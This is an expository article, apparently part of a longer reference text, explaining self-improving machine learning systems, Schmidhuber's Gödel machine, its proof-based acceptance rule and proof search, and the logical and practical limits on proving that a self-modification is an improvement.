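# Self-improving machine learning systems: rewriting one's own code by proof, by statistical test and by trial

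## What does it mean for a learning system to rewrite itself?

A machine learning system is a program whose behaviour changes with experience. People usually write two programs. One does the task, such as recognising a face or choosing a chess move. The other, the learning algorithm, adjusts the first until it does the task well, but stays as its designers wrote it. The output of a self-improving system can change the code, learning rule or stored numbers that produce the system's behaviour, and sometimes also the code that decides on the next change. Each such change is called a self-modification, and the resulting version of the system is called its successor.

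Most of these systems are agents, programs that observe, act and receive a score for how well they do. A coding agent, for example, takes in a bug report, reads the files of a software project, edits them and runs the project's tests. Today's coding agents run on a language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next piece of text. It can therefore continue a request with an answer, a plan or a working program. An agent that can write programs can also write changes to its own source code, so researchers can now test the old theoretical idea of a self-rewriting system in experiments.

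The statistician I. J. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, suggested having a good enough machine design a better one. Good (1962) worried that a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. The best-known version of his argument, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), is that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design even better machines. Good offered no method. Jürgen Schmidhuber looked for one in his diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987), where he argued that a learning system should treat every problem as at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies for solving it. He conceded that his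 experiments showed no concrete case of self-reference, and that the computers available to him were far too weak for it.

### Four things that can change

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ). Here θ is the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how the network turns input into output. Σ is the scaffold, which consists of the prompts containing the model's standing instructions, its memory, the tools it can call, and the control logic that connects them. Changing the weights requires further training, which is slow and expensive and affects everything the model does. Changing the scaffold can be as simple as editing a text file, and is as easy to undo. It can still have a large effect, since a model with no tool for running tests cannot check whether its repair worked.

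The other two parts determine how the rest changes. One is the learning rule, or optimiser. For a neural network the usual rule is to measure the error on some examples, work out for each weight which direction would reduce that error, and move the weight a small step that way:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

A system that alters this rule, even if it alters only the step size, alters every weight update that follows.

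The last part is the procedure that proposes changes. In a coding agent this is whatever reads the record of failed tasks, picks out a weakness and writes an edit to fix it. Researchers often call it the meta agent. Suppose its instructions change so that it examines ten failures together instead of one at a time. The agent solves today's tasks no better than before, but its later edits may all be better. (The boundary with the scaffold is loose here. A meta agent built from prompts and code is part of the scaffold, so an agent with permission to edit all of its own files can edit this part too.)

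A system's gains at a task need to be measured separately from its gains at improving itself. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes how to measure the second kind by training the same starting learner, L₀, twice with the same resources, once with the old procedure P and once with the new procedure P′. If J measures how well the resulting learner performs, then P′ is the better procedure when J(P′(L₀)) > J(P(L₀)). Both procedures start from the same learner because a stronger starting learner could make a mediocre procedure look good.

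### Ordinary training and self-reference

Ordinary training can make a system very capable without any self-reference. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of game-playing networks that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by playing against themselves. These networks taught themselves in the sense that they generated their own training games, but humans designed the algorithm that turned the games into new weights, and that algorithm never changed. Ren and colleagues count this as an indirect form of self-improvement, in which the agent supplies the experience and a separate update rule changes the agent. In the direct form, the agent edits itself through its own actions.

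Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, distinguish self-referential networks from conventional ones by what controls each variable. In a conventional network, only a fixed learning algorithm updates the weights. This can be written as θ ← U(θ, data), where θ is the weights and U is an update rule that θ cannot change. In a self-referential network, the update is φ ← g_φ(x), where φ is all of the network's variables and x is the incoming data. The subscript on g means that φ also determines the update function, so changing φ changes how φ will be updated next time.

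The change also has to last. A chatbot that drafts an answer, criticises it and writes a better one has improved the answer, but it starts the next conversation unchanged. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, call this local improvement. They distinguish it from persistent adaptation, where the system carries a change into later work, and from recursive development, where the change reaches the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit future updates. The test in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) is whether a retained modification changes how the next improvement comes about. Much of what is called self-improvement fails that test because it repeats optimisation under one unchanging procedure. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, find that systems have so far improved how they produce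 updates only in limited settings.

### A learner that improves the learner that improves the learner

Engineers who want the learning algorithm to improve as well can write a second program, a meta-learner, that searches for better learning algorithms. But the meta-learner is itself fixed, so the system can find only what the meta-learner's design allows. Adding a meta-meta-learner doesn't remove this limit, because a person still has to write the top level. Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis stacked levels in this way. According to *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* (Schmidhuber, 2020), the thesis applied genetic programming (breeding programs by variation and selection) to genetic programming itself, with a meta-level, a meta-meta-level and so on.

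The solution is to put all the levels into one program that can edit any of its own text. Say version 1 contains code for doing tasks, T₁, and code for making edits, E₁. E₁ rewrites both, producing T₂ and E₂, and E₂ then rewrites both again, producing T₃ and E₃. E₃ was written by an editor that was itself written by an editor, which puts it two levels up the old stack. Nobody had to write a second or third program to get there, because the levels are now successive versions of one program.

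Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a theoretical design of this kind, which rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful. He describes its meta-levels as "collapsed into one". Zhang and colleagues build the same structure in practice. Their hyperagent is a single Python program containing a task agent and a meta agent, and the meta agent may rewrite either agent, including itself. The earlier Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that also edits its own code and tests the results, but a fixed, hand-written step produces the instruction for each edit.

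Full self-reference is more an ideal than a property of any working system. In the main hyperagent experiments, the underlying language model, the evaluation and the rule for choosing which version to modify next all stayed fixed.

A program can print a complete description of itself, as Michael Sipser explains in *Recursion Theorem and Logic*, a lecture at MIT. This seems impossible because the program would need to store its whole text, which includes the storage, and so would have to be bigger than itself. Sipser's solution also works in English. Take the instruction "Write the following twice, the second time in quotes", followed by the same words in quotation marks. Anyone who obeys it writes exactly the text they were reading. The first half is an instruction and the second half is the material it works on. Because the instruction uses the material twice, once plain and once in quotes,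 neither half has to contain the whole text.

Programs can do the same, and by the recursion theorem, a program can also obtain its own full text and then carry out any computation on it. A coding agent hardly needs the theorem, since it can open its own source files like any others. The theorem matters for the Gödel machine, whose starting code has to include an exact description of itself so that the machine can prove things about it.

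### The acceptance rule

An editor that can rewrite itself can also damage itself, and the damaged editor then writes the next edit. Much therefore depends on the acceptance rule, the condition a proposed self-modification must meet before the system keeps it. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divides each round of self-improvement into generating a candidate, collecting feedback on it and deciding whether to keep it. The rules for that decision vary widely among the systems it describes. Some systems check only that the new code compiles, while others compare scores or weigh performance against cost. A memory system called A-MEM adds new notes with no separate performance check.

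A self-improving system can use a mathematical proof, a statistical test or a benchmark score to decide whether to accept a change to itself. These methods differ in what they guarantee and in what somebody has to know before applying them. Schmidhuber has worked with the first two. His 1994 system justified its self-changes with growing statistical evidence that reward was arriving faster. Because such evidence did not guarantee the best possible changes, he designed the Gödel machine, which uses proof instead.

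A small example shows the differences. A coding agent has a file-search tool that opens every file in a project and scans it for a phrase. The agent has written a replacement that builds an index of the files once and looks phrases up there. The new tool is much faster on large projects, but if the agent edits a file after building the index, the index is out of date and a search can miss the new text. The agent has to decide whether to switch to the new tool.

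A formal system consists of a precise language, axioms (statements assumed to be true) and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A proof in that system is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule, so a computer can check it mechanically. The system must be consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. In standard logic, an inconsistent system proves every statement, including that a harmful change is an improvement.

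To apply a proof rule to the search tool, the agent needs axioms that describe the computer, the code of both tools, how files can change and what work is still to come. It also needs a utility function, a formal statement of how good each outcome is, which here might reward correct repairs and penalize time spent. Schmidhuber points out that a proof only has to establish which option is better, not their exact utilities, and that this may be easy when a change doubles the speed of a subroutine with negligible overhead. If building the index takes 60 seconds and each search then saves 2, the switch saves time overall only after 30 searches, so the agent must prove from the axioms that more than 30 are coming. It must also prove that the two tools return the same results, or that any differences do too little harm to matter. It probably can't prove this for an index that goes out of date,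 in which case it keeps the old tool. A version that updates the index after every edit might pass, but the guarantee would still depend on the axioms being true. If the agent assumes that only it edits the files, and a human colleague edits one, the search can miss the new text even though the proof is valid.

**Statistical test.** This method doesn't require anyone to understand the code. The agent needs a sample of tasks that resembles its future work and a probability of error that its designers will tolerate, say 5%. It runs the old and new tools on the same 200 tasks with a time limit. Suppose they do equally well on 182, and the new tool does better on 14 of the remaining 18. If the tools were equally good, each of those 18 would be a coin toss, and the new tool would win 14 or more about 1.5% of the time. That is below 5%, so the agent switches to the new tool.

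The flaw in the index may still be there. The test gives reason to think that the gains outweigh the losses only on work like the sample, so if next month's projects involve far more editing between searches, the 1.5% doesn't apply to them. Repeated testing is also a problem, because an agent that tries 100 worthless changes at a 5% error rate can expect to accept as many as five of them. Its designers therefore have to divide a fixed total risk of error among all the tests it will ever run.

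**Benchmark score.** A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a standard way of scoring the results. If the old version solves 58 tasks out of 100 and the new one solves 61, the agent keeps the new one. This is by far the least demanding of the three rules, since the agent needs only the tasks, the scorer and two totals, but it is also the weakest. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can score differently on two runs, and a gap of three tasks may be luck. A statistical test could use the same runs, but comparing totals alone puts no limit on how often the decision will be wrong. And if the benchmark happens to contain only small projects where one search comes before any editing, the score won't reflect the flaw or most of the gain in speed.

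Selecting changes by score can also reject useful ones. Zhou and colleagues describe an agent whose searches for research papers keep failing. Its logs omit what it sends to the search tool, so it edits its logging code to include this. The searches still fail and the score does not change. In the next round, the agent finds from the new logs that it has been sending dates in a format the tool does not accept, and it fixes them. A rule that keeps only changes that raise the score would have discarded the logging edit before it could lead to this repair. A Gödel machine could in principle keep the edit, since its utility function counts all future reward, including reward from later self-modifications. It would first have to prove that better logs lead to repairs worth the resources they take.

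## How does a Gödel machine decide to change its own code?

A Gödel machine begins as a program with two parts that share one computer. The problem solver does the machine's main work. The proof searcher looks for a proof that some rewrite of the program would earn more reward than letting the current program keep running. When it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace the solver, the searcher or both. Schmidhuber named the design after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves, much as the machine's proofs refer to the machine.

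The first problem solver can be poor. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a robot needs at least a litre of gasoline an hour and lives among hidden depots. Its reward is proportional to how long it survives, and it dies when its tank runs dry, when it falls off a cliff, or after 100 years at the latest. Its initial solver might only wander about and refuel at any depot it finds. Meanwhile, the searcher tries to prove that a different use of the robot's time would keep it alive longer.

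To prove anything about a change to its own code, a Gödel machine needs a formal description of itself. Its state at step t is a string of bits, s(t), holding everything in the computer's memory: the software p, the inputs x from the environment, the outputs y and a clock. The hardware turns each state into the next by a fixed rule. The machine runs for T steps, and nobody has to know T in advance.

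### What the machine knows at the start

The usual utility function for a Gödel machine is the reward it can expect from now until the end of its life:

u(s, Env) = E_μ [ r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here Env is the state of the environment and r(τ) is the reward at step τ. E_μ is an average over possible futures, weighted by μ, a probability distribution for how the environment behaves. The sum excludes reward already earned. A designer could also choose a different formula, such as worst-case reward or reward per unit of time.

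The utility function is one of six groups of axioms in the initial software.

| Group | What the axioms describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each step of the computer changes its memory | The pointer to the current instruction moves on by 64 bits unless the program jumps |
| Reward | The value of inputs and the cost of computing and acting | Bumping into an obstacle counts as a punishment |
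| Environment | Whatever the designers know about how the world responds | The world follows some unknown but computable probability distribution |
| Uncertainty | Arithmetic, probability, statistics and the handling of symbol strings | Rules for bounding an expected reward |
| Initial state | The contents of memory at step 1, software included | Bits 7 to 9 were 010 |
| Utility | How rewards and costs combine into one goal | The formula above |

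The initial-state axioms describe where the machine starts, and the hardware axioms describe how each step follows from the one before. Together they let the machine reason about its own program. These axioms are part of the software they describe, which is possible for the same reason that Sipser's sentence can reproduce itself.

The environment axioms can be quite weak. For the gasoline robot, Schmidhuber assumes only that environments which are hard to compute are unlikely. But the machine needs some such axioms, because if the world could respond in any way to any action, hardly any rewrite would provably earn more reward than another.

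### From a proof to a rewrite

The searcher doesn't write proofs directly. It tries out proof techniques, which are small programs that write proofs. A proof technique can compute whatever it likes in a scratch area of memory. Two variables connect its work to an actual rewrite. The variable switchprog holds a program that would modify the machine, and switchbit is a single bit, initially 0, that becomes 1 when the machine commits to running that program. Only six instructions can affect the proof or these two variables:

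- get-axiom adds an axiom to the proof.
- apply-rule applies a rule of inference to two earlier lines and adds the result. If the rule doesn't fit, the machine abandons the proof technique.
- state2theorem reads part of the machine's memory and adds what it finds as a theorem, for example that bits 6 to 9 were 1001 at step 7,775,555.
- set-switchprog copies a stretch of the scratch area into switchprog.
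- delete-theorem removes a line to free memory.
- check tests whether the last line of the proof justifies running switchprog.

The first three are the only ways to add a line to the proof, so a proof technique can't add one that doesn't follow, and the machine doesn't need to verify the finished proof separately.

The state2theorem instruction is unusual because it makes a theorem from what it reads in the machine's memory, whereas a logician would normally derive a fact about a program from its code. Sometimes the fastest way to find out what a program outputs is to run it and read the result. But some parts of memory change while the machine reads them. The instruction pointer, for example, changes with every instruction of the code that reads it. So state2theorem first checks whether the bits in question will stay the same while it reads them, and does nothing if they might change.

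The check instruction looks for a line of one particular form, the target theorem:

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

The symbol ⊕ means that the given value replaces the actual one. The left side is the expected future reward if switchbit is 1 at time t₁ and the machine runs switchprog. The right side is the expected future reward if switchbit is 0 and the machine carries on as before, still searching for proofs.

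The time t₁ lies slightly in the future because checking and switching take time. If too little time remains before t₁, check does nothing and the search goes on. Otherwise, check sets switchbit to 1, waits until the clock has passed t₁ and hands control to switchprog. No other instruction can set switchbit or hand control to switchprog. Switchprog may then rewrite anything in memory except a few parts that the hardware reserves, such as the clock and the inputs.

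Switchprog is a program for making a change, so a rewrite can be as small as altering one number. Schmidhuber expects small rewrites to be easier to prove useful. He imagines a machine whose goal includes avoiding hunger and which controls an agent with an empty fridge. It is 8 p.m. and the shops close at 8:30. The machine has no time to optimise every detail of the trip, but it may be able to prove that leaving now is better than staying at home, and it can plan the route on the way. At the other extreme, a machine with a 100-year lifetime might prove that it should spend ten years building itself a faster computer.

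### Halving the run time of a subroutine

Suppose a Gödel machine has 10¹² steps left to live and spends a tenth of them, 10¹¹, in one subroutine. A proof technique has found a replacement that does the same work in half the steps, and installing it takes 10⁶ steps. Then

steps saved = ½ × 10¹¹ − 10⁶ = 49,999,000,000

The faster subroutine saves 50,000 times as many steps as the switch takes, so the machine can work with a loose estimate of the saving. If it can prove only that the old subroutine takes at least a thousandth of its time, rather than exactly a tenth, the saving is still at least 500 times the steps the switch takes. The decision also depends on when the machine finds the replacement. With R steps left, switching saves about R/20 steps, which is more than the switch takes only if R is above 20 million. With fewer steps left, the machine should keep the old subroutine.

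But the target theorem compares rewards, and saving steps doesn't necessarily raise the reward. In another of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine has to prove or disprove Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) and receives a reward of 1/t if it takes time t, so finishing sooner raises the reward. In a third example, the machine must find a short route through a network by a deadline, and its reward is 1 divided by the length of the best route so far. Saved steps help here only if the machine uses them to find a shorter route. And if a machine spends most of its time waiting for the next input, a faster subroutine may only make it wait longer.

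The proof must also show that the new code will do the old code's work well enough and that the machine will keep using it often enough, as with the file-search tool. It must show that the million steps of installation won't come at a bad moment, such as when a robot is steering along the edge of a cliff, and that switchprog will leave the rest of the software in working order.

The right side of the inequality is the value of carrying on. Suppose the searcher, if left running, would find a version of the subroutine ten times as fast after another 10¹⁰ steps. Waiting for that version would save nothing during those steps, then 90% of the subroutine's remaining 9.9 × 10¹⁰ steps, or about 8.9 × 10¹⁰. If the present switchprog halves the run time but also deletes the searcher, it saves only 5 × 10¹⁰. The machine would do better to wait, so (if its axioms are true) it can't prove the target theorem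 for this rewrite. A switchprog that halves the run time but keeps the searcher would save 5 × 10⁸ steps during the wait, and the machine could still find the tenfold improvement afterwards.

### The Global Optimality Theorem

Many search methods compare a candidate with the current version and adopt it if it is better. Such greedy methods can get stuck with a version that no small change improves, even though a quite different version would be far better. Schmidhuber uses his Global Optimality Theorem to answer the worry that the target theorem, which mentions only one candidate, is greedy too. He assumes that the utility function can be formalized and that the axioms are consistent. Under these assumptions, any rewrite the machine makes by proving a target theorem is globally optimal in the sense that running the present switchprog has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce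 a different one later.

The short proof compares the machine's two options at time t₁, which are to run switchprog or to continue its current program. The current program is still searching, and it would carry out any later rewrite for which it found a proof. The expected reward from continuing therefore already accounts for every alternative the searcher might find, possibly infinitely many, and the time needed to find each one. If a better rewrite were coming soon enough to be worth the wait, continuing would have the higher utility, and the machine could not prove that switching was better.

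The theorem is almost true by construction. Schmidhuber included the value of further search in the condition for accepting a rewrite, so an accepted rewrite is optimal among everything the search could find. All of the difficulty lies in finding a proof of the target theorem. The searcher has to prove that further search isn't expected to find something sufficiently better sufficiently soon, which is a claim about its own future behaviour.

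A rewrite may also replace the searcher and the check instruction, so the machine's later rewrites will depend on the new code. In a lecture published by Serious Science, Schmidhuber asks whether this undermines the theorem, and what stops later self-changes from being destructive. He answers that the first proof already takes them into account. The left side of the target theorem covers all the reward for the rest of the machine's life, so if switchprog would install a searcher that ruins the machine a year later, the loss lowers the left side now. The design has no stack of meta-levels because a proof that a change is useful also covers its effects on all later changes.

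The rewrite may remove the proof searcher for good. If the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action forever, as fast as possible, the searcher only takes up time. Schmidhuber's retrospective *2006* (2007) counts rewrites that destroy the searcher among the globally optimal ones. More often, the new version will contain a new searcher, and the old version has to prove that it can rely on what the new searcher proves. This can be difficult. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows, in a model based on formal logic, that a naive agent may be unable to justify even obviously safe rewrites.

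Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, reach the same guarantee with a program that simulates its own code for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and outputs a modified copy of itself. They give it an evaluator that accepts only a proof of Schmidhuber's target theorem, and a modifier that searches for such proofs. The program then makes the same rewrites in the same order as a Gödel machine, so the optimality theorem also applies to it. This suggests that the guarantee comes from the acceptance rule, and that the loop around it could be designed differently.

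### Optimal relative to what?

"Globally optimal" sounds like "the best program there could be", but the theorem promises a good deal less.

Whether a proven rewrite is actually an improvement depends first on the axioms. Zhang and colleagues write that if the axioms are consistent, the proof compares utilities correctly, but consistency isn't quite enough. Consistent axioms can still be false, and a valid proof from a false axiom can let through a harmful rewrite, as with the coding agent that assumed nobody else edited its files.

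A false axiom can also make a consistent system inconsistent later. For example, a hardware fault might flip a memory cell that, according to one axiom, always keeps its value. The state2theorem instruction then reads the new value and adds it to the proof, where it contradicts the axiom. The searcher can derive any target theorem from that contradiction. Partly for this reason, Schmidhuber thinks a realistic machine should use probabilistic hardware axioms. Under such axioms, even an observation with a probability of one in a billion doesn't cause a contradiction.

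The result also depends on the given utility function. The machine may change this function only if it can prove that the change is better according to the old one. It may change its axioms under the same condition, for instance by adding theorems it has derived from them to shorten later proofs.

Whether a rewrite is optimal also depends on the searcher, because the alternative is to wait for that searcher to find something better. The switchprog that halves a subroutine's run time and deletes the searcher was worse than waiting because the searcher would have found a tenfold improvement in only 10¹⁰ more steps. If a slower searcher would have needed the machine's whole lifetime to find that improvement, the same switchprog would be better than waiting and would count as globally optimal, even though the tenfold improvement would still exist.

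The theorem also does not account for the computing time that the searcher uses. If the solver and the searcher each get half of the computer's time, and the searcher never finds a proof, the solver runs at half speed throughout. One of the simplest rewrites Schmidhuber suggests is to change this division of time, but the machine has to find a proof before it can make even that change.

### How the machine searches for proofs

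Schmidhuber leaves the choice of the first searcher open but describes one, called Bias-Optimal Proof Search (BIOPS). It starts with a probability P(w) for every proof technique w. The simplest choice is P(w) = 2^−l for a program l bits long, so each extra bit halves the probability. These probabilities are the "bias" in the name, and they express which techniques the designers think are worth trying first. BIOPS then gives each technique running time in proportion to its probability.

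BIOPS tests proof techniques in phases numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In phase i it runs every technique w whose probability P(w) is at least 2^−i, for up to 2^i × P(w) steps. If the technique hasn't led to a rewrite by then, BIOPS undoes the technique's changes to memory and moves on to the next one. Since the probabilities add up to at most 1, all the runs in phase i together take at most 2^i steps, and this limit doubles with each phase.

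Suppose that a technique of probability 2^−20 would prove a target theorem in 1,000 steps. BIOPS first tries it in phase 20, for a single step. It gets two steps in phase 21, four in phase 22 and 512 in phase 29, which is still too few. In phase 30 it gets 2³⁰ × 2^−20 = 1,024 steps and finishes. Up to the end of that phase BIOPS has spent at most

2¹ + 2² + … + 2³⁰ < 2³¹ ≈ 2.1 billion steps

on running techniques, and undoing their changes to memory takes roughly as long again.

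A searcher that knew which technique to run would have needed 1,000 steps. Most of the difference comes from the factor 1/P(w), here 2²⁰ or about a million, and the repeated phases add a little more. Computer scientists call such a factor constant because it doesn't grow with the difficulty of the theorem. If the same technique needs a million steps for a harder theorem, BIOPS still needs about a million times that many. BIOPS is asymptotically optimal in the sense that its speed is within a constant factor of the fastest technique's, even though nobody knows which technique that is.

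The constant can still be large enough to make the search useless. A 20-bit program is only two and a half bytes long. For a 100-bit technique that needs the same 1,000 steps, BIOPS has to reach phase 110, which has a budget of about 1.3 × 10³³ steps. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would take about 4 × 10¹⁶ years to use it up.

Searching through programs that write proofs has an advantage over searching through the proofs themselves, because a short program with a loop can write a very long, repetitive proof, and BIOPS tries short programs early. The designers can also help by including an axiom that lets the machine accept specially marked inputs as theorems, so that a teacher can supply results. A program that copies such an input into the proof is very short, so BIOPS tries it almost at once. Schmidhuber warns that this may be dangerous. The machine would treat a mistaken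 theorem from the teacher as true, just as it would a false axiom.

If the first rewrite leaves BIOPS in place, BIOPS can reuse the technique that worked. It saves that technique's code and spends half of its time on techniques that begin with it and half on fresh ones. This later search is 8-bias-optimal, so in a total of N steps it will find any solution whose technique w needs at most P(w) × N/8 steps. For the 1,000-step technique of probability 2^−20, the required N is about 8.4 billion steps.

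### Levin's and Hutter's searches

BIOPS adapts the universal search that Leonid Levin published in 1973 for problems whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check, such as splitting a large number into its factors. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes the search as running all programs in parallel, giving each program of l bits a share 2^−l of the time, and checking whatever they output. If a program of length l finds the solution, the search takes at most 2^l times as long as running that program and checking its output.

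A machine that collects reward over a lifetime can't apply Levin's method directly to its own behaviour, because measuring the lifetime reward of a single policy would take the whole lifetime. The Gödel machine instead applies the method to proofs about policies. A proof about the next 10¹² steps may be only a few thousand lines long, and the machine can check it quickly.

Marcus Hutter, then a postdoctoral researcher with Schmidhuber, had already combined program search with proof search. His algorithm starts with a correct but possibly slow program p* for some problem and looks for faster programs that provably give the same answers. It runs three processes at once. One gets 10% of the time and goes through all proofs in order, looking for a proof that some program p computes the same function as p* and finishes within a time t_p(x) on input x. Another also gets 10%, and calculates these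 time limits for the input at hand. The third gets the remaining 80% and runs whichever program has the lowest limit so far, first for one step, then for two, four, eight and so on, until some program finishes. For every provably correct program p with a provable time limit, the total time is at most

5 × t_p(x) + d_p × (time to calculate t_p(x)) + c_p

where d_p and c_p are constants that don't depend on the input.

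Hutter's algorithm reduces Levin's factor of 2^l to 5. If someone someday finds a provably faster way to multiply large matrices, the algorithm will already match it to within a factor of 5 on large enough inputs, without anyone adding the new method to it. The drawback is the size of the constants, above all c_p, the time needed to find the proof. It grows as 2 to the power of the proof's length in bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of plain text, it exceeds 10³⁰² steps.

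Hutter calls his own bounds on these constants tremendous. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (2002), Schmidhuber notes that either an additive or a multiplicative constant can make a method useless in practice. He illustrates this with the last runner in an Olympic 100 metres, who is only a constant factor slower than the winner. He prefers an additive constant because the machine incurs it only once.

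Hutter's algorithm never changes how it searches. After a thousand problems, it will still split its time 10/10/80 and go through proofs in the same order, even if another split or order would obviously suit those problems better. AIXI(t,l), his design for an agent in an unknown environment, also has a fixed procedure for dividing its time among its parts. It does at least as well as any other agent within a time limit t and a size limit l, but it needs time of the order of t × 2^l. A Gödel machine could start with either method as its problem solver and then improve on it. It could also replace BIOPS with a searcher that suits its actual problems, and so reduce the constants that asymptotic analysis ignores.

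But it can do so only after it has proved a target theorem, and the original searcher has to find that first proof at its original speed. Until then, a Gödel machine is as fixed as Hutter's algorithm and has the same kind of constants. A decade after Schmidhuber published the design, Bas Steunebrink, who was working on an implementation, still described it as ongoing work in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013).

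## Why is it so hard to prove that a change is an improvement?

Work on building a Gödel machine goes back at least to Steunebrink and Schmidhuber's *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011). By 2013 Steunebrink had a working platform for it called Sleight, which runs programs inside a simulated computer. There they can read and change their own source code, variables and the record of which functions are currently running. Sleight splits its work into tiny blocks and can pause between any two of them. Steunebrink told MIRI that this gives a program about 50 million chances a second to inspect itself on an ordinary desktop computer.

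Programs on Sleight could therefore rewrite themselves at almost any moment, but they could not yet prove that a rewrite was useful. Steunebrink was still encoding the rules by which Sleight runs a program, in a form that a program on Sleight could reason about. These rules correspond to the Gödel machine's hardware axioms, so the proof searcher can't start without them. He also wondered how well existing theorem provers would cope, because automated reasoning usually assumes that the data stays the same during the reasoning, and in a Gödel machine the data includes the running theorem prover. He was not too optimistic that anyone could program such a machine, start it and wait. He was also working on systems that people would test and correct as the systems grew.

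Better engineering might solve these problems, but not those that come from logic, from the effort proofs require, or from the world the proofs describe.

### True improvements with no proof

Gödel showed in 1931 that if a formal system is consistent, includes basic arithmetic and has axioms that a computer can list, some true statements have no proof in it. The statement that a particular rewrite earns more reward can be one of them. Schmidhuber accepts that even a Gödel machine with unlimited computing power must ignore improvements it cannot prove. He adds that in some environments, with some utility functions, the machine never proves any target theorem.

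Suppose someone offers a Gödel machine a large reward for finding a contradiction in its own axioms, and the machine spends a tenth of its time looking for one. If the axioms are consistent, the search is useless and deleting it would be an improvement. But to prove that, the machine would have to prove that its axioms are consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. A designer could add an axiom stating that the old ones are consistent. The machine could then prove that the old search was useless, but it still couldn't prove that the enlarged set was consistent.

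Schmidhuber replies that "these restrictions should not worry us", because humans can't do much either if a rewrite's usefulness has no proof. He is right that a mathematician using the same axioms can't find a proof that doesn't exist, but people also act on evidence. A programmer who had watched the search fail for ten years would probably delete it. The machine can't reason this way with its probability axioms, because ordinary probability theory gives every mathematical statement a probability of 0 or 1, however unsure anyone is about it.

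The example also depends on the search having no time limit. If the machine is known to have 10¹² steps left, and the search would get 10¹¹ of them, the machine only has to prove that the search will find nothing in those 10¹¹ steps. If that is true, a record of every step would prove it, but writing the record takes longer than running the search. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers can avoid the mathematical problems of infinite sets by using only finite ones, which are enough for a finite universe. For a machine with a known, finite lifetime, the difficulty is then the amount of computation a proof requires rather than incompleteness.

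### No method for every program

The mathematician Henry Rice published a theorem in 1953 that seems even more discouraging. He proved that if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has the property.

If a checker could tell whether any given program is a correct file-search tool, it could also tell whether any program Q ever finishes. It would only need to check a tool that first runs Q, ignores the result and then searches correctly. That tool is correct if Q finishes, but never returns anything if Q runs forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can tell, for every Q, whether it finishes, so the checker can't exist.

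But a self-improving agent only has to judge the changes it proposes, not every program, and it can propose changes that are easy to judge. Rice's theorem permits a checker that answers "yes", "no" or "don't know", so an agent whose new tool gets a "don't know" can rewrite the tool more simply and try again. For example, it could use a loop that visits each file in a finite list once and does a fixed amount of work on each, which plainly finishes.

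Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, gives an example of how much a known structure helps. An agent has to learn a yes-or-no rule about whole numbers by asking a teacher questions. It knows that the rule picks some of a number's last three binary digits and answers yes if an odd number of them are 1s. Asking about 1, 2 and 4 reveals which digits the rule picks, and therefore the answer for every whole number. Asking about 3, 5 and 6 isn't enough, because two rules can give the same answers for those numbers but different answers for 1.

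Three tests can amount to a proof here because the agent knows the form of the rule. Lu proves that no program can extract such knowledge from arbitrary code. No single method can take any two programs that always finish and produce a finite list of test inputs such that, if the programs agree on the list, they agree on every input. If the programs differ, trying inputs one by one eventually finds a difference, but if they don't, the search never ends. To replace a tool with an equivalent one, an agent therefore needs a proof suited to those two tools.

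### Proofs that cost more than they save

Even when a proof that a change is an improvement exists, finding it may take more computing time than the change saves. Suppose a new tool saves a coding agent one minute of computing per task, and proving the tool correct takes 100 hours of computing. The agent has to complete 6,000 tasks to recover that time. If it spends 100 hours on each of 50 tools and proves only one correct, it has to complete 300,000.

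Proofs take much more work when people write them. The standard example is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's memory and keeps applications apart). Verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

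Changing the program then requires more proofs. Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the seL4 proofs, has been extending them to the version for AArch64 processors. In 2024 it finished proving that the kernel behaves as specified, in 2025 that applications can't make unauthorised changes, and in August 2026 that they can't learn information without authorisation. An agent that rewrites itself several times a day couldn't wait that long for proofs.

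### The missing axioms about the world

Even if finding proofs took no computation, the agent would still need true axioms about the world. The file-search tool is an improvement only if future tasks involve enough searching, which nobody can derive from the code.

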